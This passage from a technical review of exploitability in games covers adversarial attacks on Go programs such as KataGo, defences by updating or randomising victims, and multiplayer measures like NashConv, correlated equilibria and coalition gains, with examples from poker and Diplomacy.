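Letting the attacker search more with the model that takes less compute did not raise its win rate, because looking further ahead did not make up for wrong predictions of KataGo's replies. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, puts 8 visits near the most that this attacker could handle, and even with the full model its win rate fell to 8% at 16 visits.

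Training can reduce the attacker's need for a full model of the victim. An early version of the cyclic attacker, which had trained against KataGo with up to 256 visits, did better with the full model than with the one that takes less compute. The final version, which had trained against much deeper search, did no better with the full model at up to 128 victim visits. Wang and colleagues could not test it at much higher visit counts because simulating the victim's search takes too much compute.

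The researchers found signs that simulating KataGo's search would help the attacker when KataGo used a million visits. The attacker lost nine of 50 games at that setting, and in five of those losses it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. The researchers went back to those five positions and had the attacker simulate different amounts of KataGo's search.

| Simulated KataGo visits | Positions in which the attacker found the winning move |
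|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 |

A rough simulation can therefore help even when it uses far fewer visits than the real search. Simulating 100 visits for each of the attacker's 600 would add about 60,000 visits per move, far fewer than KataGo's million. Five positions are too few to show how much the attacker's overall win rate would rise.

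### Attacks on unfamiliar programs

An attacker with no access to its target can train against another program and hope that both have the same flaw. Wang and colleagues tried this by playing the cyclic attacker against two other superhuman Go programs without retraining it. The attacker's search still predicted KataGo's moves, which often differed from its new opponents' replies. One of the researchers, a Go expert, also learned the attack from game records and then played it without a computer's help. *Human games*, on the project's website, describes his matches.

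| Attacker | Victim | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic attacker | Leela Zero, up to 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 (6.1%) | 3–12% |
| Cyclic attacker | ELF OpenGo, 80,000 visits | 5 of 142 (3.5%) | 1–8% |
| Human expert | Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | 6 of 9 (67%) | 30–93% |
| Human expert | JBXKata005, a top-ranked bot on a public server | 14 of 15 (93%) | 68–99.8% |

An attacker that wins 6.1% of its games has an average payoff of −0.88, which is useless as a lower bound on exploitability. The wins are still strong evidence of a shared flaw, because human amateurs beat this attacker, while even the best human players almost never beat these programs. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer similarly lost 2.5% of games to the same attacker at 512 visits.

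The expert's results are more serious. He knew the general idea of the attack and could adapt it to each opponent, which the program could not do. In his one loss to JBXKata005, he captured the ring of stones as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones, a handicap that would almost guarantee a professional the win. He won games against KataGo and Leela Zero, each at 100,000 visits. If he played each colour about equally often, the lower end of his interval against JBXKata005 gives a lower bound of 0.36 on the bot's exploitability.

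Other players later used the cyclic attack on several more programs, including FineArt, a closed-source program made by Tencent. Keeping FineArt's network private did not protect it from an attack developed against a public one.

Finding the flaw took far more access to KataGo than using it did. The cyclic attacker discovered the method through about a million training games with gray-box access, and the expert then learned it from the records.

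### Victims that update, randomise or limit games

Nearly all of these measurements assume that the victim is frozen. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, because retraining could introduce new problems. An attacker who can run a copy of the victim can also keep that copy frozen while training against it, even if the original changes.

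If the original has changed by the time the attacker uses what it learned, the attack may fail completely. Bui and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. An attacker who trains against constant rock learns to play constant paper, and then loses every round if the victim switches to scissors. For small changes, they prove a bound:

$$|Y(\varepsilon) - Y^*| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln 2}\;R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

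Here $Y^*$ is what the best attacker earns against the original victim. $Y(\varepsilon)$ is the least that the best attacker can earn against any victim whose policy differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. $R$ is the largest difference between the players' rewards in one step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

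In practice, the bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap can never exceed $200R$, and the bound is below that only when $\varepsilon$ is less than about 0.0003. The bound also allows a new best attacker for each version of the victim, so it does not show how well an old attacker would do against a new version.

Retraining the victim can stop a known attack but leave the victim exploitable. When Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the attacker, the attacker's win rate fell to around 10%. They then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one originally had, this time by tripping the runner. KataGo's updates followed the same pattern.

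A victim that kept updating while the attacker was still learning might do better. Tseng and colleagues suggest this kind of defence but did not test it. Their results are somewhat encouraging, because learning to beat a known attacker took much less compute than finding the next attack. But the victim's operator would have to notice the attack early and collect enough examples of it, which they could not do while the attacker was training against a private copy.

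Randomising is different from updating, because a policy with fixed probabilities is still frozen. It can nevertheless make the victim less exploitable. Suppose the victim chooses between policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ with equal probability before each game, and does not reveal its choice. If $u(\tau,\pi)$ is attacker $\tau$'s average payoff against policy $\pi$, then

$$\max_\tau \tfrac12\big[u(\tau,\pi_A)+u(\tau,\pi_B)\big] \;\le\; \tfrac12\max_\tau u(\tau,\pi_A)+\tfrac12\max_\tau u(\tau,\pi_B).$$

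If the defender picks among several policies at random and the attacker can't see which one was picked, the attacker has to use one policy against all of them. This can make the defender much less exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors each have an exploitability of 1, but a player who picks among the three with equal probability each round has an exploitability of 0.

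Randomising between policies helps only if they have different weaknesses. The passing attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo's 2022 network without search, but only about 22% against an older copy. If KataGo had chosen between the two at random, this attacker would have won about 61%, though a new attacker trained against the mixture might do better. The ninth-round cyclic attacker could beat every earlier version of Tseng and colleagues' defended KataGo, so switching among those versions would have offered little protection.

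A limit on the number of games mainly hurts attackers who have to learn by playing. At ten games a day, the passing attacker's 91,800 training games would take 25 years. Casper and colleagues note that developers who offer a model only through their own servers can impose such a limit. White-box access would help an attacker learn from fewer games, but these developers usually keep the weights on their servers too. A limit would not have stopped the Go expert, who had learned the method before he played his first game against JBXKata005.

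### Worst case or realistic threat

Results from attackers with extensive access can seem to overstate the danger. Johanson and colleagues remarked that an opponent without Hyperborean's complete strategy was unlikely to win the full 135 mbb/h from it. Winnings in limit hold'em have a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per hand, so even a player who already had the best response would need around 5,300 hands to show at 95% confidence that it was winning. Learning that response from play alone would take far longer.

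The case for taking the exact score seriously is that nobody can be sure what future opponents will know. Developers may publish the weights, an attacker may obtain a copy, or an attack developed against a similar program may also work on this one. An exact score covers all these cases, but a score from a trained attacker does not, even if that attacker had white-box access.

The Go results show that, for one kind of weakness, giving the attacker extra access need not overstate how exploitable an agent is. Wang and colleagues' attackers needed gray-box access, but a person could learn the cyclic attack and use it against other programs without querying their networks. No comparable result exists for Hyperborean's 135 mbb/h. A best response to a poker program may combine many small advantages, each in a different situation, while the cyclic attack relies on one pattern that an expert can recognise.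 Johanson and colleagues' remark is therefore still plausible for limit hold'em, but it would have been misleading if applied to KataGo.

Wang and colleagues also point out that people can play a public bot as often as they like and adjust their strategy while the bot stays the same. KataGo's code and weights are public, so its opponents could also study them, as a white-box attacker would. Extensive access is therefore realistic for some programs, even if few opponents make full use of it.

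Developers can usually give their own testers more access than outside attackers will have. Casper and colleagues call this a defender's advantage and argue that developers should use it to find flaws first. They also argue that outside auditors may need white-box access, which companies may prefer not to grant. Their football results support this for audits with a limited budget, because an auditor without access to activations could run out of time before finding a flaw the developer's own team would find quickly.

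## Measures for games with more than two players or shared interests

With more than two players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, a NashConv of zero means only that no player could gain by changing only their own policy. It no longer guarantees any player a minimum payoff.

### Why the guarantee disappears

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who lowers a player's payoff must raise their own. At an equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain by deviating, so they cannot harm the player by deviating either. With a third player, a deviation can harm the player without benefiting the opponent who deviates, because the third player can gain what the player loses.

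*Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which three players are at an equilibrium and all earn 0. The first player then switches to an action that still earns them 0 but lowers the second player's payoff to -1 and raises the third player's to 1.

Two opponents can also profit from a joint change that neither would make alone. Suppose three players each secretly choose heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. When everyone chooses at random, each player is the odd one out a quarter of the time and collects 1 half of the time, for an average of

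$$\tfrac14\times(-2)+\tfrac12\times 1 = 0.$$

Always choosing heads, or always tails, also averages 0 against two random opponents. Nobody can gain alone, so NashConv is zero.

If players 2 and 3 both choose heads every round while player 1 still chooses at random, player 1 matches them half the time and loses 2 the other half, for an average loss of 1 per round. If only one of them switched to heads, player 1 would still break even.

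No other policy would protect player 1. Opponents who know how often player 1 chooses heads can both pick the side that player 1 chooses less often, which costs player 1 at least 1 per round. But if the opponents have to commit first, and randomise independently, player 1 always has a reply that at least breaks even. Therefore

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2,\pi_3}u_1 = -1 \;<\; 0 = \min_{\pi_2,\pi_3}\max_{\pi_1}u_1.$$

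These two numbers would be equal in a two-player zero-sum game, but here they differ, so the game has no single value against which to measure a player's loss.

### Equilibria that fail when mixed

A second problem appears even with two players if they share an interest. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) uses a game in which each player chooses $a$ or $b$, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. NashConv is zero whether both choose $a$ or both choose $b$.

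One training run may settle on $a$ and another on $b$. If a player from the first run meets a player from the second, both earn 0. Either could gain 1 by switching, so the new pair has a NashConv of 2, even though each player's original pair had a NashConv of 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, any combination of equilibrium policies from different runs is also an equilibrium, so this problem does not arise.

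This can also happen when players have no shared interest. In the odd-one-out game, "everyone chooses heads" and "everyone chooses tails" both score zero. A player from the tails group who joins two players from the heads group loses 2 every round.

NashConv doesn't measure which equilibrium players will settle on, a problem game theorists call equilibrium selection. This matters in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players compete for territory but need each other's help to win it. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without human data to play the version in which players cannot talk. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant. In the full game, one DORA playing against six agents based on human play did no better than average, while one human-like agent playing against six DORAs lost by a wide margin. The paper presents this as evidence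 that the game has many equilibria, some of them very different from human conventions.

### The sum or the largest gain

Let $g_i(\pi)$ be player $i$'s term in NashConv, the most that player could gain by deviating alone. Some researchers report the largest term instead of the sum,

$$g_{\max}(\pi)=\max_i g_i(\pi),$$

which limits what any single player could gain. With $n$ players, the sum lies between $g_{\max}$ and $n$ times $g_{\max}$. In a six-player game, two papers could score the same policies and publish numbers that differ by a factor of six.

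The sum can stay the same despite a change that matters to one player. In another of Li and Huang's examples, two players could each gain 1 by deviating. One of them does so, which reduces that player's possible gain to 0 but raises the opponent's to 2. NashConv stays at 2, while the largest possible gain rises from 1 to 2.

For training, however, the sum of the players' gains may be the better target. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* adjusts all players' policies in small steps that reduce either the sum or the largest gain. The test game was three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, in which each player has 20 information sets. Minimising the largest gain directly left it at 0.0236 after 20,000 iterations, while minimising the sum brought it down to 0.0016. The paper attributes this to the sum changing more smoothly,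 which makes each step more informative for choosing the next.

The choice of score also affected a comparison between algorithms. In the same five-card game, the new method did about as well as fictitious play when scored by the largest gain, but much better when scored by the sum. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly responds to the others' average past play. With six cards, fictitious play did better on both scores. Running fictitious play for 1,000 iterations and then switching to the new method gave the best results, with both scores well below 0.0001.

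As in the two-player case, readers cannot rely on a score's name to know what it measures. This paper uses "exploitability" for the largest gain, while *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) uses it for the sum of the gains.

### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Outside two-player zero-sum games, self-play with CFR and similar solvers approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium. The players' actions may depend on each other in this equilibrium because the learners adapt to the same history of play.

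A traffic light is an example of such a link. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing. A driver who goes while the other stops earns 1, a driver who stops earns 0, and each loses 10 if both go. The light picks one driver at random, with equal probability, to go and tells the other to stop. If both obey, each earns 0.5 on average.

Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over everyone's actions, such as the one the light produces. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, measure its distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium by

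$$\text{CCEDist}(\mu)=\sum_i\max\Big(0,\;\max_{a_i'}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]\Big).$$

This covers a player who must decide whether to ignore the recommendation before seeing it. A driver who always stops would earn 0, and one who always goes would average −4.5. Both are worse than obeying, so the score is zero. Without the outer maximum, a player whose best fixed action is worse than following $\mu$ would contribute a negative term, which would cancel another player's gain.

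A correlated equilibrium also protects against players who see their own recommendation and then decide. Its gap is

$$\sum_i\max_{\phi_i}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[u_i(\phi_i(a_i),a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big],$$

where $\phi_i$ may replace each recommended action with a different one. The traffic light passes this test as well, since a driver told to stop knows that the other driver is about to go.

Both scores assume that the players' actions stay correlated. If the light breaks and each driver still goes half the time, but independently, they crash a quarter of the time and each averages $\tfrac14\times1-\tfrac14\times10=-2.25$. Either could gain 2.25 by always stopping, so NashConv is 4.5, although the original distribution had a gap of zero. A low correlated gap is therefore little evidence of how an agent trained in self-play will do with players it didn't train with.

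Coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) are easier to find than Nash equilibria, but calculating one exactly still requires considering every combination of the players' actions. Anthony and colleagues tested solvers in Colonel Blotto, where players divide coins among several fields. With five players, six coins and three fields, each player has only 28 actions, but the table of combinations has 17.2 million entries. Fictitious play with sampled responses reduced CCEDist, the distance from a CCE, to 0.3 or less in this game and in a four-player one. After six hours, ordinary fictitious play was still more than three times as far from equilibrium.

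### Coalitions and the joint worst case

To protect against players who deviate together, researchers can let every group $C$ of up to $k$ players change policies at once and measure the group's total gain:

$$K_k(\pi)=\max_{|C|\le k}\;\max_{\pi_C'}\sum_{i\in C}\big[u_i(\pi_C',\pi_{-C})-u_i(\pi)\big].$$

With $k=1$, this measure is the largest gain any single player can get by deviating. The total gain is the right quantity if coalition members can share their winnings. If they can't, game theorists usually count only deviations that make every member better off, and they call a set of policies a strong equilibrium if no coalition has such a deviation.

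A player can also ask for the worst payoff that all the others together could inflict,

$$W_i(\pi_i)=\min_{\pi_{-i}}u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

This measure gives a lower bound on the agent's payoff, which NashConv no longer does. It does not assume that opponents want to win, so it also covers those who would accept a lower payoff to harm the agent. The table applies the measures to three ways of playing the odd-one-out game.

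| Policies | NashConv | Largest individual gain | Largest gain for a pair | Player 1's worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Everyone chooses heads | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Player 1 chooses tails, the others heads | 2 | 2 | 3 | −2 |

NashConv does not distinguish the first two rows, but the last two columns show that random play is safer. It is also the best available. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so some pair always earns a total of 0 or less. That pair could earn at least 1 if both players chose the side that the third player chooses less often, so the pair's gain is at least 1 whatever the players do.

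Seven players form 21 pairs and 127 groups of any size, and computing each group's best response may be hard. Partners who can see each other's cards act as one player, so the ordinary recursion finds their best response. Partners who see only their own cards act like one player who forgets half the information at every turn. The recursion works only with perfect recall, and finding the best joint policy without it is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

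The joint worst case may also be too harsh to be useful. Six Diplomacy players who agreed in advance to destroy the seventh would probably succeed against any policy, so every agent would get almost the same score. MacQueen and Wright offer a milder version, which they call vulnerability:

$$\text{Vul}_i(\pi,S)=u_i(\pi)-\min_{\pi_{-i}'\in S}u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}').$$

Here $S$ is the set of opponents considered possible. If $S$ contains every policy, vulnerability measures the drop to the joint worst case. If $S$ contains only policies that other people might have trained, vulnerability measures how large the drop could be when agents from different training runs meet.

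MacQueen and Wright also prove an upper limit on vulnerability for games that nearly split into separate two-player contests, each with a constant total payoff. If $\delta$ is the error from treating the game this way, and $\gamma$ is the most a player could gain by deviating within one contest, then

$$\text{Vul}_i \le (n-1)\gamma+2\delta.$$

The test used three-player Leduc poker and 30 sets of policies that CFR+ had learned from different starting points. On average, $\delta$ was 0.009 and $\gamma$ was 0.004, which limits an agent's vulnerability to about 0.026. The limits averaged 2.5 times the measured vulnerability, so an agent lost about 0.01 against the least favourable opponents from other runs. $\delta$ and $\gamma$ were both much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players develop private conventions.

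These results help explain why self-play has worked in multiplayer poker even though it is not guaranteed to. CFR+ also came within 0.013 of a Nash equilibrium in every run, although an earlier study had reported 0.130 for CFR. However, the vulnerability figures cover only opponents trained in the same way, and they give no upper limit on what two players could win by attacking the third together.

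### Games with very many players

With thousands of players, one person's choice hardly affects the others. Mean-field games simplify this situation by assuming infinitely many similar players, each of whom responds only to the behaviour of the crowd. Let $\mu^{\pi}$ describe the crowd when everyone follows policy $\pi$, and let $J(\pi',\mu^{\pi})$ be the payoff of one player who follows $\pi'$ within it. Exploitability is then

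$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\mu^{\pi})-J(\pi,\mu^{\pi}).$$

Suppose commuters choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and each route takes 10 minutes plus 20 times the share of commuters who use it. If everyone takes the bridge with probability 0.6, the bridge takes 22 minutes and the tunnel 18, for an average of 20.4. One commuter who always took the tunnel would save 2.4 minutes on average, so exploitability is 2.4 minutes. Exploitability is zero when the commuters split evenly.

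The compute needed for this calculation does not grow with the number of players, because it involves one crowd and one best response. If payoffs change smoothly with the crowd, the error from treating a real population of $N$ players as infinite typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. The measure covers only one player deviating alone. If a large group switched to the tunnel together, the crowd would change and the score would no longer apply.

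### What it costs to measure and to search

Checking whether a set of policies is an equilibrium is much easier than finding one, because NashConv takes only one best response for each player. Finding a Nash equilibrium with three or more players is PPAD-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every game. According to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, an exact solver took 1.1 seconds for three-player Kuhn poker with four cards but had not solved the five-card version after eight hours.

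The time needed for checking still grows quickly with the number of players, because each extra player enlarges the game tree. Li and Huang timed exact evaluation in Kuhn poker, using a deck with one more card than there were players.

| Players | Time for one exact evaluation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003–0.004 s |
| 4 | about 0.05 s |
| 5 | 1.1–1.4 s |
| 6 | 24–32 s |

Each added player multiplied the time by roughly 20.

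Li and Huang needed these scores to test whether searching during play is safe. Many poker programs compute a complete policy in advance, called a blueprint, and then recompute it during play for the part of the game they have reached. In two-player zero-sum games, a suitable method guarantees that recomputing does not make the program more exploitable. That guarantee fails with more players, partly because value can move from one opponent to another.

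Li and Huang compared three ways of recomputing one player's policy. The simplest plays a best response to the blueprint. The other two solve a modified game in which each opponent may decline to continue and instead take the payoff expected under the blueprint. One of these, the "corrected" version, also uses every player's earlier actions to estimate which cards they hold. Li and Huang called an update harmful if it raised the largest individual gain by more than 0.02 antes.

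| Three-player game | How the program recomputed | Harmful updates | Updates that passed the safety check | Largest rise after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best response | 80% | 5% | 0.0068 |
| Kuhn | Option to decline | 29% | 41% | 0.0182 |
| Kuhn | Option to decline, corrected | 20% | 43% | 0.0170 |
| Leduc | Best response | 12% | 80% | 0.0094 |
| Leduc | Option to decline | 2% | 86% | 0.0135 |
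| Leduc | Option to decline, corrected | 2% | 87% | 0.0083 |

The safety check computes one best response for each opponent within the recomputed part of the game. From these it derives an upper limit on how much the update could raise the largest gain, and the program keeps its blueprint if the limit exceeds 0.02. The limit has four parts:

$$g_{\max}(\text{new})\le g_{\max}(\text{blueprint})+A+\varepsilon+\sum_q M_q+\Theta.$$

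Here $A$ is the profit that the blueprint left uncollected in that part of the game, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of it that the update still misses. The term $M_q$ is what opponent $q$ could gain there beyond its promised payoff, and $\Theta$ accounts for changes in the total payoff. In poker without a house fee, $\Theta$ is zero.

The check rejected every harmful update, but in Kuhn poker it also rejected many harmless ones. With six players, it took about 27 seconds, while the recomputation took 170 minutes. The check works only if the program solves to the end of the game, so it does not yet cover programs that stop early and estimate the remaining value.

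### One attacker against two copies of Solly

In games too large for exact best responses, researchers can train an attacker for one seat and fill the other seats with copies of the victim. Dewey and colleagues trained DQN attackers this way for each seat of three-player Liar's Poker, which has about $10^{17}$ states.

These attackers won about 0.25 units per round from well-trained versions of Solly, and the amount did not differ materially between the seats. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. Because the game is zero-sum, Solly's own payoffs in the three seats add up to zero, so the three attackers' gains add up to about 0.75, which is a lower bound on NashConv. The largest individual gain is at least 0.25.

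The attacker's 0.25 comes from both copies together, so each loses about 0.125 per round on average. Two attackers trained together against a single copy might win much more, so 0.125 is not the most that one Solly could lose. Dewey and colleagues did not train such a pair, but they did test Solly against pairs of elite human players. It won 17 ± 15 units per 100 hands, which is too uncertain to show that it was the better player.

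In a preliminary test against two copies of the language model o3, Solly lost 3 units per 100 rounds, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12. Dewey and colleagues suspect subtle collusion. The models bid predictably, which reveals their digits, and each takes the other's bids at face value, so one copy can use the information the other gives away. Two opponents can have some of the effect of a coalition without intending to, simply because they play alike.

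### Exploiters in Diplomacy

Anthony and colleagues measured exploitability in Diplomacy as the margin by which one attacker beats six copies of the victim. Between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ combinations of orders are legal on each turn, so computing an exact best response is infeasible. Their attacker samples possible orders for itself and a few sets of orders from the victims' policy. It then chooses the orders that lead to the best positions on average, as estimated by a neural network. Like local best response in poker, it looks only one turn ahead, and its score is a lower bound on exploitability.

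The victims came from three training methods. One was iterated best response, which trains each new policy to beat the latest one. The other two were versions of fictitious play, which trains each new policy to beat a mixture of all earlier ones. A player as strong as the victim would score one seventh, or 14.3%, against six copies of it, but the strongest attackers won 48%.

Anthony and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, meant to resemble a person who has seen only a few of the victim's games. It took its candidate orders from a network that imitates human players and judged positions with a network from a separate training run. The table gives the lower bounds found when each attacker sampled four sets of the victims' orders. The scores appear to be margins over 14.3%, since some other scores in the same tables are negative.

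| Victim | Weaker attacker | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | 0.129 | 0.341 |
| Fictitious play, first version | 0.262 | 0.364 |
| Fictitious play, second version | 0.140 | 0.411 |

The second version of fictitious play looks fairly safe against the weaker attacker but is the most exploitable against the stronger one. Adding a one-turn search to the victim made it less exploitable in some cases. For iterated best response, the search lowered the strongest attacker's margin from 0.341 to 0.187.

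Anthony and colleagues warn that agents can get a low score without being good players. Seven agents could follow a fixed script and unite against anyone who departs from it. A lone attacker would then do badly, although the agents might play poorly against anyone who did not know the script. Exact NashConv has the same problem, because it would be low for any group that reliably punishes deviators.

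### Learned responses in continuous games

Some games let players choose any location, price or amount, so a program cannot list all the actions. Martin and Sandholm train a set of policies $x$ and a set of responses $y$ at the same time, using

$$\phi(x,y)=\sum_i\big[u_i(y_i,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big].$$

The highest value of $\phi$ over all possible responses is NashConv. The responses learn to raise $\phi$, and the policies learn to lower it.

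A small change in a policy can completely change the best response to it. For example, if one player earns $xy$ and the other loses the same amount, the first player's best choice of $x$ reverses whenever $y$ changes sign. A method that learns a single response would have to relearn it each time. Martin and Sandholm address this with two methods. One trains a neural network that takes all players' policies as input and outputs a response for each player. The other keeps ten candidate responses per player and uses whichever works best.

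They ran 64 trials in each game and compared both methods with a range of earlier gradient-based algorithms. The two new methods did best in a security game, where an attacker picks a point in a square and a defender tries to place one or two guards close to it. The new methods also came closest to equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker, where the three policies have 96 parameters in total. In three-player matching pennies, the first two players each try to match the next player and the third tries not to match the first. The new methods converged on this game, while the others diverged.

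Because the responses are learned, the value of $\phi$ during training is only a lower bound on NashConv. Training an independent attacker against the frozen policies afterwards would help to show whether a fall in $\phi$ reflects better policies.

### NashConv or a chosen population

There is a strong case for keeping NashConv as the common measure. It is zero only at an equilibrium, it applies to every game, and it does not depend on which opponents a researcher chose. Two laboratories that compute it exactly for the same policies will get the same number, provided they agree on whether to sum the players' gains or take the largest. The 2026 papers on equilibrium solving and safe search both rely on scores of this kind to show that one method works better than another.

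The opposing argument is that the test should match the agent's purpose. Dewey and colleagues made games against people their main test because an equilibrium policy might not win when the other players are not at the same equilibrium. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, likewise call performance with humans the ultimate test. Their agent, SearchBot, played 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, scored 26.6% (standard error 3.2 points) and ranked 17th among 901 players. Attackers trained against a network that imitates SearchBot scored at least 42%. The two results are compatible because hardly any human opponent would know SearchBot well enough to do the same.

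A population score has the same weakness as any tournament result, since the ranking can depend on who takes part. Anthony and colleagues tested one agent at a time against six opponents, which were either copies of DipNet, a network that imitates human play, or a mixture of their own trained agents.

| Agent | Score among six DipNets | Score among the trained agents | Strongest attacker's margin |
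|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | 20.7% | 16.4% | 0.341 |
| Fictitious play, first version | 26.4% | 9.3% | 0.364 |
| Fictitious play, second version | 19.4% | 17.6% | 0.411 |

The agent that did best when playing among imitators of human play did worst among the trained agents, and the least exploitable agent did not come first in either test.

NashConv is the better choice for comparing algorithms that solve the same game, especially where exact best responses can be computed. If an agent will play one seat in a game with people, its score in a suitable population is more informative, and a trained attacker can then show how much that score depends on opponents not having learned to exploit it. The population has to resemble the players the agent will meet. For example, DORA might have looked far stronger in a league split equally between its own copies and human imitators than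 it did as the only copy among imitators.
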